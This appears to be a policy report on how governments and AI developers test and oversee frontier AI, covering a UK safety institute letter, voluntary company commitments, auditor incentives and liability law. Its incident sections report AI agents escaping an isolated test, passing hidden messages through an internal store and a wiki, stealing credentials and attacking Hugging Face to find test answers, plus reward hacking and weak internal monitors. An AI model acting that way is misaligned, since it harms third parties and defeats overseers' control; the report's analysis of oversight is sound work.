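| For each day they worked, OpenAI's researchers directed almost six eight-hour days of work by agents, up from half a day at the start of the year | OpenAI | How much of that work was useful |
| OpenAI's research agents did work in September that it valued at about twice its researchers' pay, leaving out shares | OpenAI | Whether the results were worth that much |
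| Models are improving about twice as fast as before | METR, a non-profit evaluator, using internal data | Whether the gain will last |

Most of these figures measure how much of the work AI does, not how much faster research goes. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. AI also helps with the work that people still lead, so METR's estimate of a doubling is plausible. The speedup could still fade, for example if experiments have to wait for computing power, and the AI Security Institute says there are reasons to expect that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

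The larger difficulty is that all four figures come from the companies. Britain created the institute so that it wouldn't have to take developers' word for things, but it has had to ask them about what may be the most important question. Although AISI can test a model itself, it can't count the agents that OpenAI uses internally.

The directors had more evidence of their own about safety. AISI's tests of OpenAI's newest model gave them reason to doubt that models will keep behaving in tests as they do in use, or that one model can reliably check another. People can't easily do that checking instead. Anthropic's internal platform runs about 30,000 agents at once, and people read only about one in 2,000 of the records that an automated monitor flags, according to ai-monitor's account of the letter.

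de Zoete and Burnikell told Burnham that there are "no known methods" for making sure a model always acts as its developers intend. They judged that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, in words quoted by The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A lack of evidence that a method will work doesn't show that it will fail, and the directors didn't claim that it did. They believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, "though remain highly uncertain".

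### The prime minister's response

Burnham read two passages of the letter aloud the next day to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, and published the whole letter that afternoon. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He also proposed four guardrails for other governments to adopt:

- People keep control of AI at every level, and can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
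- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts check how well developers manage the risks.
- AI serves good purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham told MPs that the experts in the third guardrail might even work inside the companies, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

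Britain leads the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at their summit that November. AISI is to publish proposals for international standards before the group meets in Miami in mid-December 2026. The Prime Minister's Office has also offered AISI's help to other countries and asked companies to be transparent, but the plan does not yet oblige companies to do anything. The plan may also struggle abroad. President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). A compact without the United States would miss most of the leading developers.

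As in April, politicians stated the message more strongly than the experts had. The directors called the prospect of recursive self-improvement "highly uncertain". Burnham told the committee that it seemed to have "come a lot closer in recent months", and warned of a "dangerous tipping point". The Straits Times attributed the first of Burnham's phrases to AISI, but in Byrne's transcript it is his own comment on the letter. Burnham may well be right, but the experts' own words are a better source for what they think.

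Company leaders also influenced the response. Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier, and told MPs that some people in the industry were worried and wanted governments to intervene. Liam Byrne, the MP who had raised the subject, pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how it uses AI to keep AI safe. A company can be sincerely worried about AI and still withhold evidence that others need to assess the risks for themselves.

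### Advisers, universities and non-profits

A government can get a good deal of technical knowledge without hiring experts. In November 2026, METR, a private organisation, published tests of how well public models can do AI research (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Its president had already testified at a U.S. Senate hearing about incidents involving AI agents, and METR published the testimony (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

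Whittlestone and Clark accepted that outsiders should do some of the work, especially where it needs deep expertise. They gave three reasons for keeping the core work in government. Officials who run the measurements can choose questions that matter for policy, the tools remain available for the next problem, and the state gains staff who can advise other departments. The last reason seems the most important, because a government with no experts can't tell whether the consultants it hires are good.

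Universities can do careful work that nobody in government has time for. The taskforce helped set up Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol, partly so that more safety research could run on it. But an academic who needs publications may prefer studying a new question to repeating a useful test for the fifth time, and peer review takes months, whereas Kendall and Jarvis had eight days. A government could contract a university team to work faster, though at some point the team would in effect become a government laboratory.

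Hiring staff doesn't get rid of conflicts of interest. An engineer who came from OpenAI and hopes to go back has a reason to stay on good terms with it, and so does a consultant who has it as a client. A government can at least make its own staff declare their shares and wait before returning to industry.

Knowledge inside government may also not reach parliament. In a letter of 7 September 2026, the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI's director that it had asked to meet the institute in July, and that nobody had confirmed the request until that week. If parliament can't question the government's experts, it has to trust ministers' accounts of what those experts know, just as ministers without their own experts have to trust companies.

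The argument supports having a permanent group of public employees who know enough to ask the right questions and check the answers, with outsiders doing much of the remaining work. It doesn't establish how large the group should be, or whether it needs its own institute or could be part of an existing agency.

### Secret information and unreleased models

Testing whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent may require facts that governments keep secret. This is the best reason for doing some of the testing inside government, but governments don't need a dedicated body to do it. They can give contractors security clearance or use existing agencies. In the US, the NSA, which existed long before frontier AI, runs the classified tests.

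A tester may also need a version of the model that customers cannot buy. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, which is the only way to find out what the models could do if someone got past those safeguards. It would be reckless for a developer to offer such a version to the public, but it might offer one to a government laboratory or a private evaluator it trusts. Being a government body therefore helps a tester get access, but is not essential.

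Public status does not guarantee access either. Anthropic voluntarily let AISI test Mythos Preview in April. Later, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, and an opposition leader raised the matter in parliament, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. To be sure of seeing the next model, a government needs a legal right to see it. Without one, the developer decides how much to show the government, and can show the most when the results are likely to make its product look good.

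### Borrowing another country's findings

Most countries have no leading AI developer and could read the British government's published findings. A model has the same abilities in Nairobi as in London, so there is little point in 20 governments each paying to run the same test, such as The Last Ones.

Governments created an international network of institutes partly to avoid that waste. In its *Fourth progress report*, from May 2024, the AI Security Institute hoped the network would pool work on standards, testing and research, divide it more efficiently and make it simpler for companies to deal with many countries. The network launched that November. In December 2025 it was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from its name too. Its founding members include Australia, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

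Borrowed expertise is most useful for facts about the model itself and less useful for anything that depends on where people use it. Safeguards that hold in English may fail in Swahili or Telugu, and the network's members have run joint tests to look for such gaps. British officials also can't tell Kenya which Kenyan hospitals rely on a model, or how well the country's power company has secured its computers.

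A government that relies on another country's testing also learns only what that country is willing to share. AISI publishes its general results but keeps its most dangerous tests secret, and the American government classifies some of its own tests. Even an ally might withhold a finding about a flaw that its spies were using. If every country waited for another to do the testing, nobody would do it. The network depends heavily on Britain, whose institute has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart.

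A country like Kenya or Australia would probably get most of the benefit from a small team that can read foreign evaluations critically and repeat the parts that depend on local languages and systems. The team would also need to be easy to reach, unlike Australia's institute, which heard about the Medicare breach nine days after OpenAI reported it.

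## Why developers' own safety testing may not be enough

The companies that build frontier AI do most of its safety testing themselves and usually decide which outsiders may test it too. Rishi Sunak, who created Britain's institute as prime minister, objects to this. "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," he said in an interview carried by The Star. "That is the job of democratic institutions."

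One objection to developers testing their own models is that they have a conflict of interest. A developer decides how hard to look for dangers in its model, but if it finds a serious one, it may have to delay the release, pay for repairs or publish something that puts off customers.

Sunak's phrase covers several failings that need different remedies. A law could require a minimum amount of testing, but it wouldn't stop a developer from explaining away what it finds. An outside examiner could judge the results more impartially, but only those the developer hands over. A duty to report bad results would help if a developer withholds them, though it wouldn't uncover dangers that nobody had looked for.

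A developer's own safety testing can miss problems even when everyone involved is honest. An engineer who has spent a year on a model may believe that an odd result is a glitch, and a manager with a launch date to meet has a reason to agree.

### The case for self-policing

Developers are better placed than anyone else to find faults in their models because they hold the training records and can test early versions months before release. After its agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI reviewed its training and found that agents had sometimes earned rewards for exploiting faults in their environment, which may have taught them to do it again (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*). Britain's testers could not have found this, because companies don't tell them how they train their top models.

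Developers also have reputations to lose. A bank won't hand its records to a model it expects to leak them, even if a court might later award it damages. OpenAI paused some of its work after the July break-in and delayed the release of Astra, its next major model.

Most of what the public knows about misbehaving AI agents in 2026 also comes from the companies. Anthropic disclosed the four break-ins by its Claude models, and Meta has said that one of its own models hacked a real system during testing. OpenAI keeps a public list of incidents by month in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. Even the Medicare breach came to light because OpenAI told Australia about it, though it did so late.

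This record is less reassuring than it looks because it leaves out any incidents that companies have kept hidden. Any list of known incidents will therefore make companies seem forthcoming. A more informative measure would be how often companies were the first to disclose problems that outsiders could also have discovered, but there are too few such cases to calculate a rate.

Outside testers find problems that developers miss, as Britain's institute has with every leading model it has tested. They would find some of these even if developers had no conflict of interest, because a second reviewer usually catches something the first one missed. The findings are therefore a good reason to have outside testers, but weak evidence that developers are careless.

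In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, whereas some testers of GPT-4 had been given six months. One GPT-4 tester said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. That is probably true, but automated tests are best at repeating checks that someone has already thought of.

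### Whether companies kept their promises

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Among other things, they promised to test models before release, share information about risks and protect their models from theft. Nine more companies had joined by the following summer.

Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They turned the commitments into a detailed list of actions and awarded points where they found public evidence that a company had taken them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting *model weights*, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. They averaged 17% on that commitment, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

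A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence. A company that had excellent security but disclosed nothing about it would get the same score as one with no security at all, so the study is a poor guide to what companies actually did. But the lack of public evidence is also a problem for anyone relying on voluntary promises, because a customer or a minister couldn't tell those two companies apart either.

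At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies also promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. The frameworks would explain what level of risk the companies considered intolerable and how they would keep risks below that level. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria based on how other dangerous industries manage risk. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%.

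The companies never agreed to those 65 criteria, so a low score doesn't mean a company broke its promise. But a company could keep its promise to publish a framework by publishing one that committed it to very little.

Vague wording also makes it hard to tell whether a company has broken a commitment. Google made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available to the public in March 2025 and published a short initial safety document about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaching its Seoul commitments. Google said it was honouring them. It had labelled the early version "experimental", and nobody was responsible for deciding whether making an experimental model public counted as releasing it.

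### How OpenAI missed its own agents' break-in

A break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, showed in July 2026 how a developer's own safety testing can fail. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had disabled certain safeguards for the test and relied on an isolated environment to contain the models. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face while looking for the answers to the test.

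According to Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, about 1,200 agents had been passing messages to one another through an internal software store that OpenAI never meant them to use that way, and roughly 700 took part in the attack. Their article, Sabin's, and Willison's (2026) timeline, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, show that OpenAI had many chances to notice.

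| Date in 2026 | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The agents' activity continued |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the message board | Staff on call decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents overloaded the software store and caused an outage | OpenAI cancelled stolen credentials, deleted the messages and fixed the flaw |
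| 11 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced an attack by AI agents | OpenAI got in touch, not knowing that the agents were its own |
| 19 July | OpenAI identified an attack on its own systems | It investigated and began cancelling credentials |
| 20 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that it already had, because the attacker had used them | OpenAI realised that its agents were the attacker |

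Hugging Face, the victim, raised the alarm. It said it had detected the intrusion itself and used its own AI systems to reconstruct more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions within hours, according to Free Press Journal's *Explained* (2026). A smaller company might never have noticed, leaving OpenAI to work out on its own where the credentials came from.

The failure here was in how people read the warnings, not in how much OpenAI tested. The agents escaped from a demanding test, and OpenAI's security tool worked. The staff on call in June may have made an honest mistake that an independent examiner could also have made. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

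Still, an examiner with no stake in the project might have asked in May why agents were on the internet when they weren't supposed to be, but only if the examiner had been inside the company reading its records. As in the Medicare case, a test before release would have missed most of the activity, because 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never released. A duty to report escapes promptly would have helped more than such a test.

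### The outside investigation

OpenAI did invite outsiders to investigate. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days on it. They had more than a thousand long transcripts and over a million message-board entries, far too much for three people to read, so they gave much of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models involved in the break-in.

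OpenAI also let the researchers examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the sightings in May and the week in which OpenAI worked out what its agents had done. They couldn't use the research model behind most of the attack. They had six days, and one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said that their understanding "shifted greatly" during their last visit, when they obtained a much fuller set of data. More time might have changed it again.

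Some of these limits may have had good reasons, such as security or lack of time, but Jackson and Ford object that the company under investigation decided on them. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers, similarly said that the public shouldn't have to depend on companies volunteering to bring in investigators.

The outsiders' work was still valuable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's own report, unlike METR's, contains essentially none of the models' reasoning in their own words. Readers need that reasoning to judge for themselves whether the agents were confused or knew they were breaking rules.

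In October 2026, METR found several weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents internally, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026). OpenAI said it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR had not checked this claim.

Chi Onwurah, the British MP who chairs the Commons science committee, cited the Hugging Face incident in a letter to the AI minister on 4 September. She asked what companies had to report after such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

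### What American companies have agreed to

The US government addressed the same question with two more voluntary arrangements. In August it finished the framework under which developers may let officials test powerful models before release. In September it agreed with the companies on how they would check themselves.

The framework is hard to assess because the government has kept it secret. According to three people familiar with it, cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026), it addresses the cybersecurity risks of the leading American models and exempts open-weight ones. The exemption is easier to defend while open-weight models are behind the frontier, but they are only a few months behind in cyber skills, and a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

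Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that officials also withheld the measures they would use to judge models. The framework's text was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Keeping the classified tests secret makes sense, since publishing them could help attackers and let developers train models to pass. It's harder to see why the White House would also withhold companies' start date.

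President Trump signed an accord on self-policing AI development with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, then posted it online on 29 September, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Each company is to set up strong internal controls, hire an independent external auditor to check whether those controls work, and form a board committee to consider the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing". The signatories also accepted that it might make sense to make these steps law later.

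An external auditor is a real improvement on a company that checks only itself, and a board committee could overrule a manager who is in a hurry to launch. But the board works for the shareholders, and under the accord the auditor's report goes to the board even if the danger it describes mostly threatens other people.

Trump promised to name someone to oversee the accord and suggested a committee of about ten people. In November ABC News reported that the administration had not said how it would monitor whether companies complied. ABC also reported that CAISSI, the government's civilian testing centre, had stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed, and that members of Congress began asking why in August.

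Researchers could score the 2023 promises because enough evidence was public. Scoring the 2026 promises will be much harder unless the companies or the government publish what the auditors and testers find.

### Why it matters who chooses the tester

Someone who agrees with Sunak that AI companies shouldn't be relied on to check their own safety might still prefer private examiners to public ones. Private firms can pay more, hire faster and compete with each other. But they need customers, and the customer is usually the company they examine.

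A developer can get a misleading result even from testers who are all competent and honest. Suppose a model has a dangerous flaw that any one laboratory has an 80% chance of finding. If the developer hires one laboratory and publishes whatever it finds, the flaw slips through 20% of the time. If the developer hires five, and is free to publish only the result it likes best, the chance that at least one of them misses the flaw is

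1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

This calculation assumes that the laboratories miss things independently. If they all use similar tests, it overstates the developer's chance of getting a clean report. But it still shows why, even when testers are honest, it matters who picks them and whether every result must be published.

The best evidence on whether company-funded testing is reliable comes from factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there hired and paid private auditors to measure their emissions, and the auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). For a randomly chosen group of plants, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Auditors in that group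 were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things together, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment. AI testing is also harder to check, because two good laboratories may disagree about how dangerous a model is, whereas an inspector can simply measure a chimney's emissions again. Still, the experiment is unusually strong evidence that people in the same profession can behave quite differently depending on who chooses and pays them.

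### The proposal for a clearinghouse

A proposal from September 2026 would bring a similar system to AI. In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh suggest a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors against minimum standards. Developers that joined would pay fees to fund the audits, and the clearinghouse would assign each one an auditor.

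The proposal deals well with the problem of developers choosing their own examiners, but its weakness is that joining would be optional. The Gujarat factories had to be audited, whereas a developer with something to hide could stay out of the clearinghouse. Membership might become hard to refuse if large customers insisted on it, or if Congress made it a condition of selling to the government.

Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer supervised private auditors to government testers partly because they think recent Supreme Court decisions will weaken the independence and expertise of federal agencies. That is a reasonable worry about an agency that tests models itself, but it also applies to their clearinghouse, the office that assigns the auditors, because a president who can pressure a testing agency can presumably pressure that office too.

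They also point out that nobody relies on carmakers' or drug companies' own word about safety. That is broadly right, though these companies do far more of their own testing than the comparison suggests. American carmakers certify for themselves that their cars meet federal standards, and the government checks a sample after the cars go on sale. Drug companies run and pay for their own clinical trials, but the regulator examines the data and can refuse to approve the drug. In both cases, manufacturers do much of the testing and judge some of the results themselves, but an outside body can review all of it and fail them.

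### What car testing suggests

When the US government crash-tests cars for its safety ratings, it chooses the models and gets the cars from ordinary dealers, so that manufacturers can't supply specially strengthened ones. Private laboratories run many of the tests under contract. A public programme can therefore use private testers, as long as the government picks the laboratory and owns the results.

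American drivers benefit from the safety ratings of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a private tester funded by insurance companies. Insurers pay when people get hurt, so they want accurate ratings. AI has no equally powerful private group that pays for harm and so has such a clear interest in finding safety problems.

The diesel emissions scandal is a closer parallel to AI in one respect. Volkswagen programmed its cars to recognise an official emissions test and run cleanly until it was over, much as a model might behave well because it detects that it is being tested. Researchers at West Virginia University, working for a non-profit organisation, discovered the cars' higher emissions by measuring exhaust gases on ordinary roads. They had no legal power to make Volkswagen explain the results, and the company offered technical excuses for more than a year. It confessed in September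 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its next diesel models.

Outside testers can buy a car from a dealer, but they can test an unreleased frontier AI model only if the developer gives them access.

### Which tests a public body should run

*Public vs Private Bodies: Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations and Audits?* (2024), by Merlin Stein, Milan Gandhi and colleagues, examines nine auditing systems in other industries. It concludes that the choice of tester should depend on how much harm a failure could do, how sensitive the information is and how expensive it is to verify a company's claims. It therefore recommends dividing the work among different testers.

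In a *black-box* test, the tester can only give the model inputs and look at its outputs, as a customer would. Stein and his co-authors think private auditors could do most of these tests under public supervision. They would also have private firms check a company's management and security, since many already do this in other industries. But they want public bodies directly involved in the most safety-critical tests, especially *white-box* tests, in which the tester can inspect the model's inner workings, and *grey-box* tests, in which the tester gets some of that access. Those tests could expose trade secrets or dangerous knowledge, and outsiders can't easily repeat them to catch a mistake.

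This is a sensible division, although a study of other industries can't prove that it would work for AI. The study also suggests that a large jurisdiction such as the US or the EU might need hundreds of public staff for this, as regulators of nuclear power and medicines do. Britain's institute, among the biggest in the world, has about 100.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the tester | Who sees the results |
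|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own tests | The developer | The developer | The developer, which decides what to publish |
| Auditor under the US accord | Presumably the developer | Presumably the developer | A committee of the company's board |
| Proposed clearinghouse | Developers that join, through fees | The clearinghouse | Depends on the rules it adopts |
| UK AI Security Institute | Taxpayers | The developer, by granting or refusing access | The developer and the government, and the public in part |
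| US crash-test ratings | Taxpayers | The government | Everyone |

Developers don't pay Britain's institute, but they can choose whether to let it test their models, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. METR, a private organization, is in much the same position. It says it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, but it still needs their permission to carry them out. In this respect, the right to demand access matters more than whether the tester is public. Parliament could give private testers that right, just as private auditors already have a legal right to see a British company's accounts.

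Sunak's remark about democratic institutions points to a limit of private auditing. An auditor can report how much a model helps novices with a dangerous experiment, but neither the developer nor a firm it pays has the authority to accept that risk on everyone else's behalf. This is a strong argument for having public institutions decide what to do about test results, but a weaker one for having public employees run every test.

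Public officials can also have conflicts of interest, even before an industry tries to influence them. Ian Hogarth, who chairs Britain's institute, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. In her letter asking about Hugging Face, Onwurah also complained that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, was taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic while intending to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds AI research.

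## Why markets and lawsuits may not prevent serious harm

A developer can test a model thoroughly, report the results honestly and still release it when waiting would be better for the public, because the developer and its customers don't bear all of the harm. Economists call harm to people outside a transaction an *externality*. A company that buys an AI agent cares about the agent's price and how well it works. It has little reason to pay extra to make the same model less useful to someone attacking a hospital in another country.

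Several incidents in 2026 harmed outsiders in this way, and some, such as the attack on Hugging Face, didn't arise from a sale. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* reports that OpenAI's agents also took over a German wiki and used it as a hidden message board, and that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during testing.

### What competition does to safety

Markets are better at preventing harm when the customer is the person who gets hurt. If customers know a product is dangerous, they pay less for it or buy something else, so the seller has a reason to make it safer even if nobody can sue.

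*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells AI access to competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give bad legal advice. The developer and the agencies can both pay for extra safety training. Competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The developer may spend too little, because its safety training helps every agency but it can't charge them for the full benefit. A legal minimum raises safety in the model, though a strict one cuts profits and could slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market.

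Tsoy's model covers routine errors and leaves out catastrophes. It also counts only the accident costs that the businesses bear, such as damage to their reputations. The developer may therefore underinvest in safety even apart from harm to strangers.

Competition between developers can also penalise caution. Suppose two developers have equally good models, and both would like three more months to study a worrying test result. If both wait, neither loses much, because their customers have no better model to switch to. If only one waits, it may lose customers to the other, and the public is exposed to the other's model anyway. Each has a reason to release its model whatever the other does, although both might welcome a rule that made them wait.

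Some companies have behaved as though they were in this position. LawAI describes calls by the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to slow AI development. In October 2026, Anthropic gave US lawmakers its own draft safety bill (Ghaffary, 2026, *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers*). But a company may also want rules because its smaller rivals can't afford to follow them. OpenAI also chose on its own to delay its Astra model after the Hugging Face attack, so the penalty for waiting alone doesn't always stop a company from doing so.

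A national law solves this problem only among the companies it covers. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, most of the Republicans stressed the need to compete with China, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). That is a serious objection to long delays, but a much weaker one to measures that hardly slow companies down, such as reporting incidents.

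### Shavell's four factors

The Trump administration would rather rely on the courts than on new rules. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is "that the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). The idea is good in principle, because a developer that had to pay for all the harm it caused would have to weigh that harm like any other cost, and could decide for itself which precautions were worth taking.

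In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, examined when legal liability works better than safety rules. He compared the two on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether the injurer may escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Developers usually know their models better than regulators do, which is an argument for liability, because it lets developers choose their own precautions. A badly informed regulator may demand expensive measures that achieve little. But governments know some things that developers don't, because they hold secrets about weapons and can compare results from several companies. A developer that underestimates a danger also won't worry enough about being sued over it.

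Regulation has an advantage over lawsuits for the worst harms because companies may be unable to pay for them. Once a company has lost everything it owns, any further harm costs it nothing. Lawyers call an injurer that can't pay in full *judgment-proof*. A large developer could easily compensate a business whose files its AI agent deleted, but no developer could pay for a pandemic. A start-up would run out of money at a much lower level of harm.

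The case for regulation is also stronger when a developer may escape a lawsuit because victims can't tell who or what harmed them. A company may never learn that the thief who stole its data used an open-weight model. Australia found out about the Medicare breach only because OpenAI reported it. Victims who do identify the model still have to prove their case. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) explains that a developer may argue that nobody could have foreseen what its agent did, or that a user who got past the safeguards broke the chain of causation. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI laws, says that evidence of a developer's carelessness is usually inside its laboratory, where outsiders can't see it.

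Liability costs less to run than regulation, because a regulator has to pay its staff every year while courts act only after someone is hurt. But the difference is smaller than one might expect, partly because lawsuits are expensive. In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2008) cites estimates that legal and other administrative costs come to at least a dollar for every dollar that victims receive. Frontier AI also has only a handful of developers, so supervising them would take far fewer people than inspecting every restaurant.

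Liability therefore suits AI harms that are moderate and easy to trace, such as a bank's losses from a faulty AI agent, while regulation suits those that are enormous or hard to trace, such as an attack with a biological weapon. Shavell thought the law in 1984 roughly followed this pattern, with lawsuits for typical accidents and direct rules for major hazards to health and the environment.

### A precaution that a developer would decline

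Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, and its developer could pay at most $10 billion. A precaution that costs $40 million a year would halve the chance. The table compares this case with one in which the true chance is only 1 in 10,000.

| Per year | Chance of 1 in 1,000 | Chance of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm without the precaution | $100 million | $10 million |
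| Expected harm the precaution prevents | $50 million | $5 million |
| Expected liability it saves the developer | $5 million | $0.5 million |
| Cost of the precaution | $40 million | $40 million |
| Net effect on society | Gain of $10 million | Loss of $35 million |

At the higher chance, society gains from the precaution, but the developer would spend $40 million to save $5 million. So it would decline, even if it understood the risk perfectly and knew that a court would hold it liable. The precaution would be worth buying only if the developer were able to pay at least $80 billion in damages.

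Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, gives the general version. A company chooses how much to spend on care, *x*, so as to minimise

*x* + *p*(*x*) · *q* · min(*h*, *y*),

where *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident, *q* is the chance that victims sue, *h* is the harm and *y* is what the company owns. Society would want it to minimise *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. The two are the same only if victims always sue and the company can pay in full. In the example, victims always sue. If they did so only half the time, the precaution would save the developer just $2.5 million.

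A rule requiring the precaution would fix the problem if the chance of disaster were 1 in 1,000, but it would waste $35 million a year if the chance were 1 in 10,000. The rule breaks even at 1 in 1,250. A government might reasonably pay more than the expected harm to avoid a disaster of this size, but it would still need some idea of how likely the disaster was.

The regulator can't find that out by waiting. Ten years without a disaster would be about 99% likely at the higher chance and 99.9% likely at the lower one, so a clean record would barely help the regulator tell which is right. It would have to learn from tests, near misses and developers' internal records. The case for regulation therefore depends on how much the regulator knows.

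Even a well-informed regulator may set one standard for companies that pose different risks. In Shavell's model, such a standard requires too much of the safer companies and too little of the more dangerous ones. His usual solution is to combine a moderate minimum standard for everyone with liability that leads the riskier companies to take more precautions. If companies can pay for only a small part of the harm, or victims rarely sue, liability adds nothing and precautions depend on the standard alone.

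### Making liability stronger

Under the ordinary rule of *negligence*, someone who causes harm has to pay for it only if they took too little care. Under *strict liability*, they have to pay even if they were careful. Courts apply strict liability mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove what went wrong inside a laboratory, and developers could not defend themselves by showing that others did the same. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* points out that under the *Bolam* test in English law, professionals aren't negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of their peers accepts, provided the practice is logically defensible. If every developer skipped the same check, each might have a defence.

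But strict liability doesn't give a company more money, so the developer in the example would still decline the precaution. The $5 million figure already assumes that it always has to pay. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that strict liability fits an AI system that works like a simple, defective tool, but fits less well when a person and an agent plan something together. Developers also don't collect all the benefits of their models, so making them pay for all the harm could discourage some useful products.

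*Punitive damages*, which exceed the victim's loss, can make up for injurers escaping some lawsuits. If only one in four victims sues successfully, Shavell's formula is to award each successful victim four times their loss, so that the injurer's expected payment equals the total harm. Larger awards don't help if the company can't pay for even the original harm.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has proposed using punitive damages in smaller cases to cover disasters too large for anyone to pay for. Suppose that for every $100 billion disaster, the same carelessness causes ten smaller accidents. Courts could add $9 billion to the damages for each small accident to cover the $90 billion the developer couldn't pay after a disaster. The $40 million precaution would then be worth buying. But a court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that hadn't happened,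 the same problem a regulator faces. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, so the extra $9 billion would be hard to justify unless the small accident had done about $1 billion of harm.

Compulsory insurance deals more directly with a company's inability to pay. If the developer had to insure against the full $100 billion, and the insurer could check whether it had taken the precaution, the fair premium would drop by $50 million a year. The developer would spend $40 million to get that reduction.

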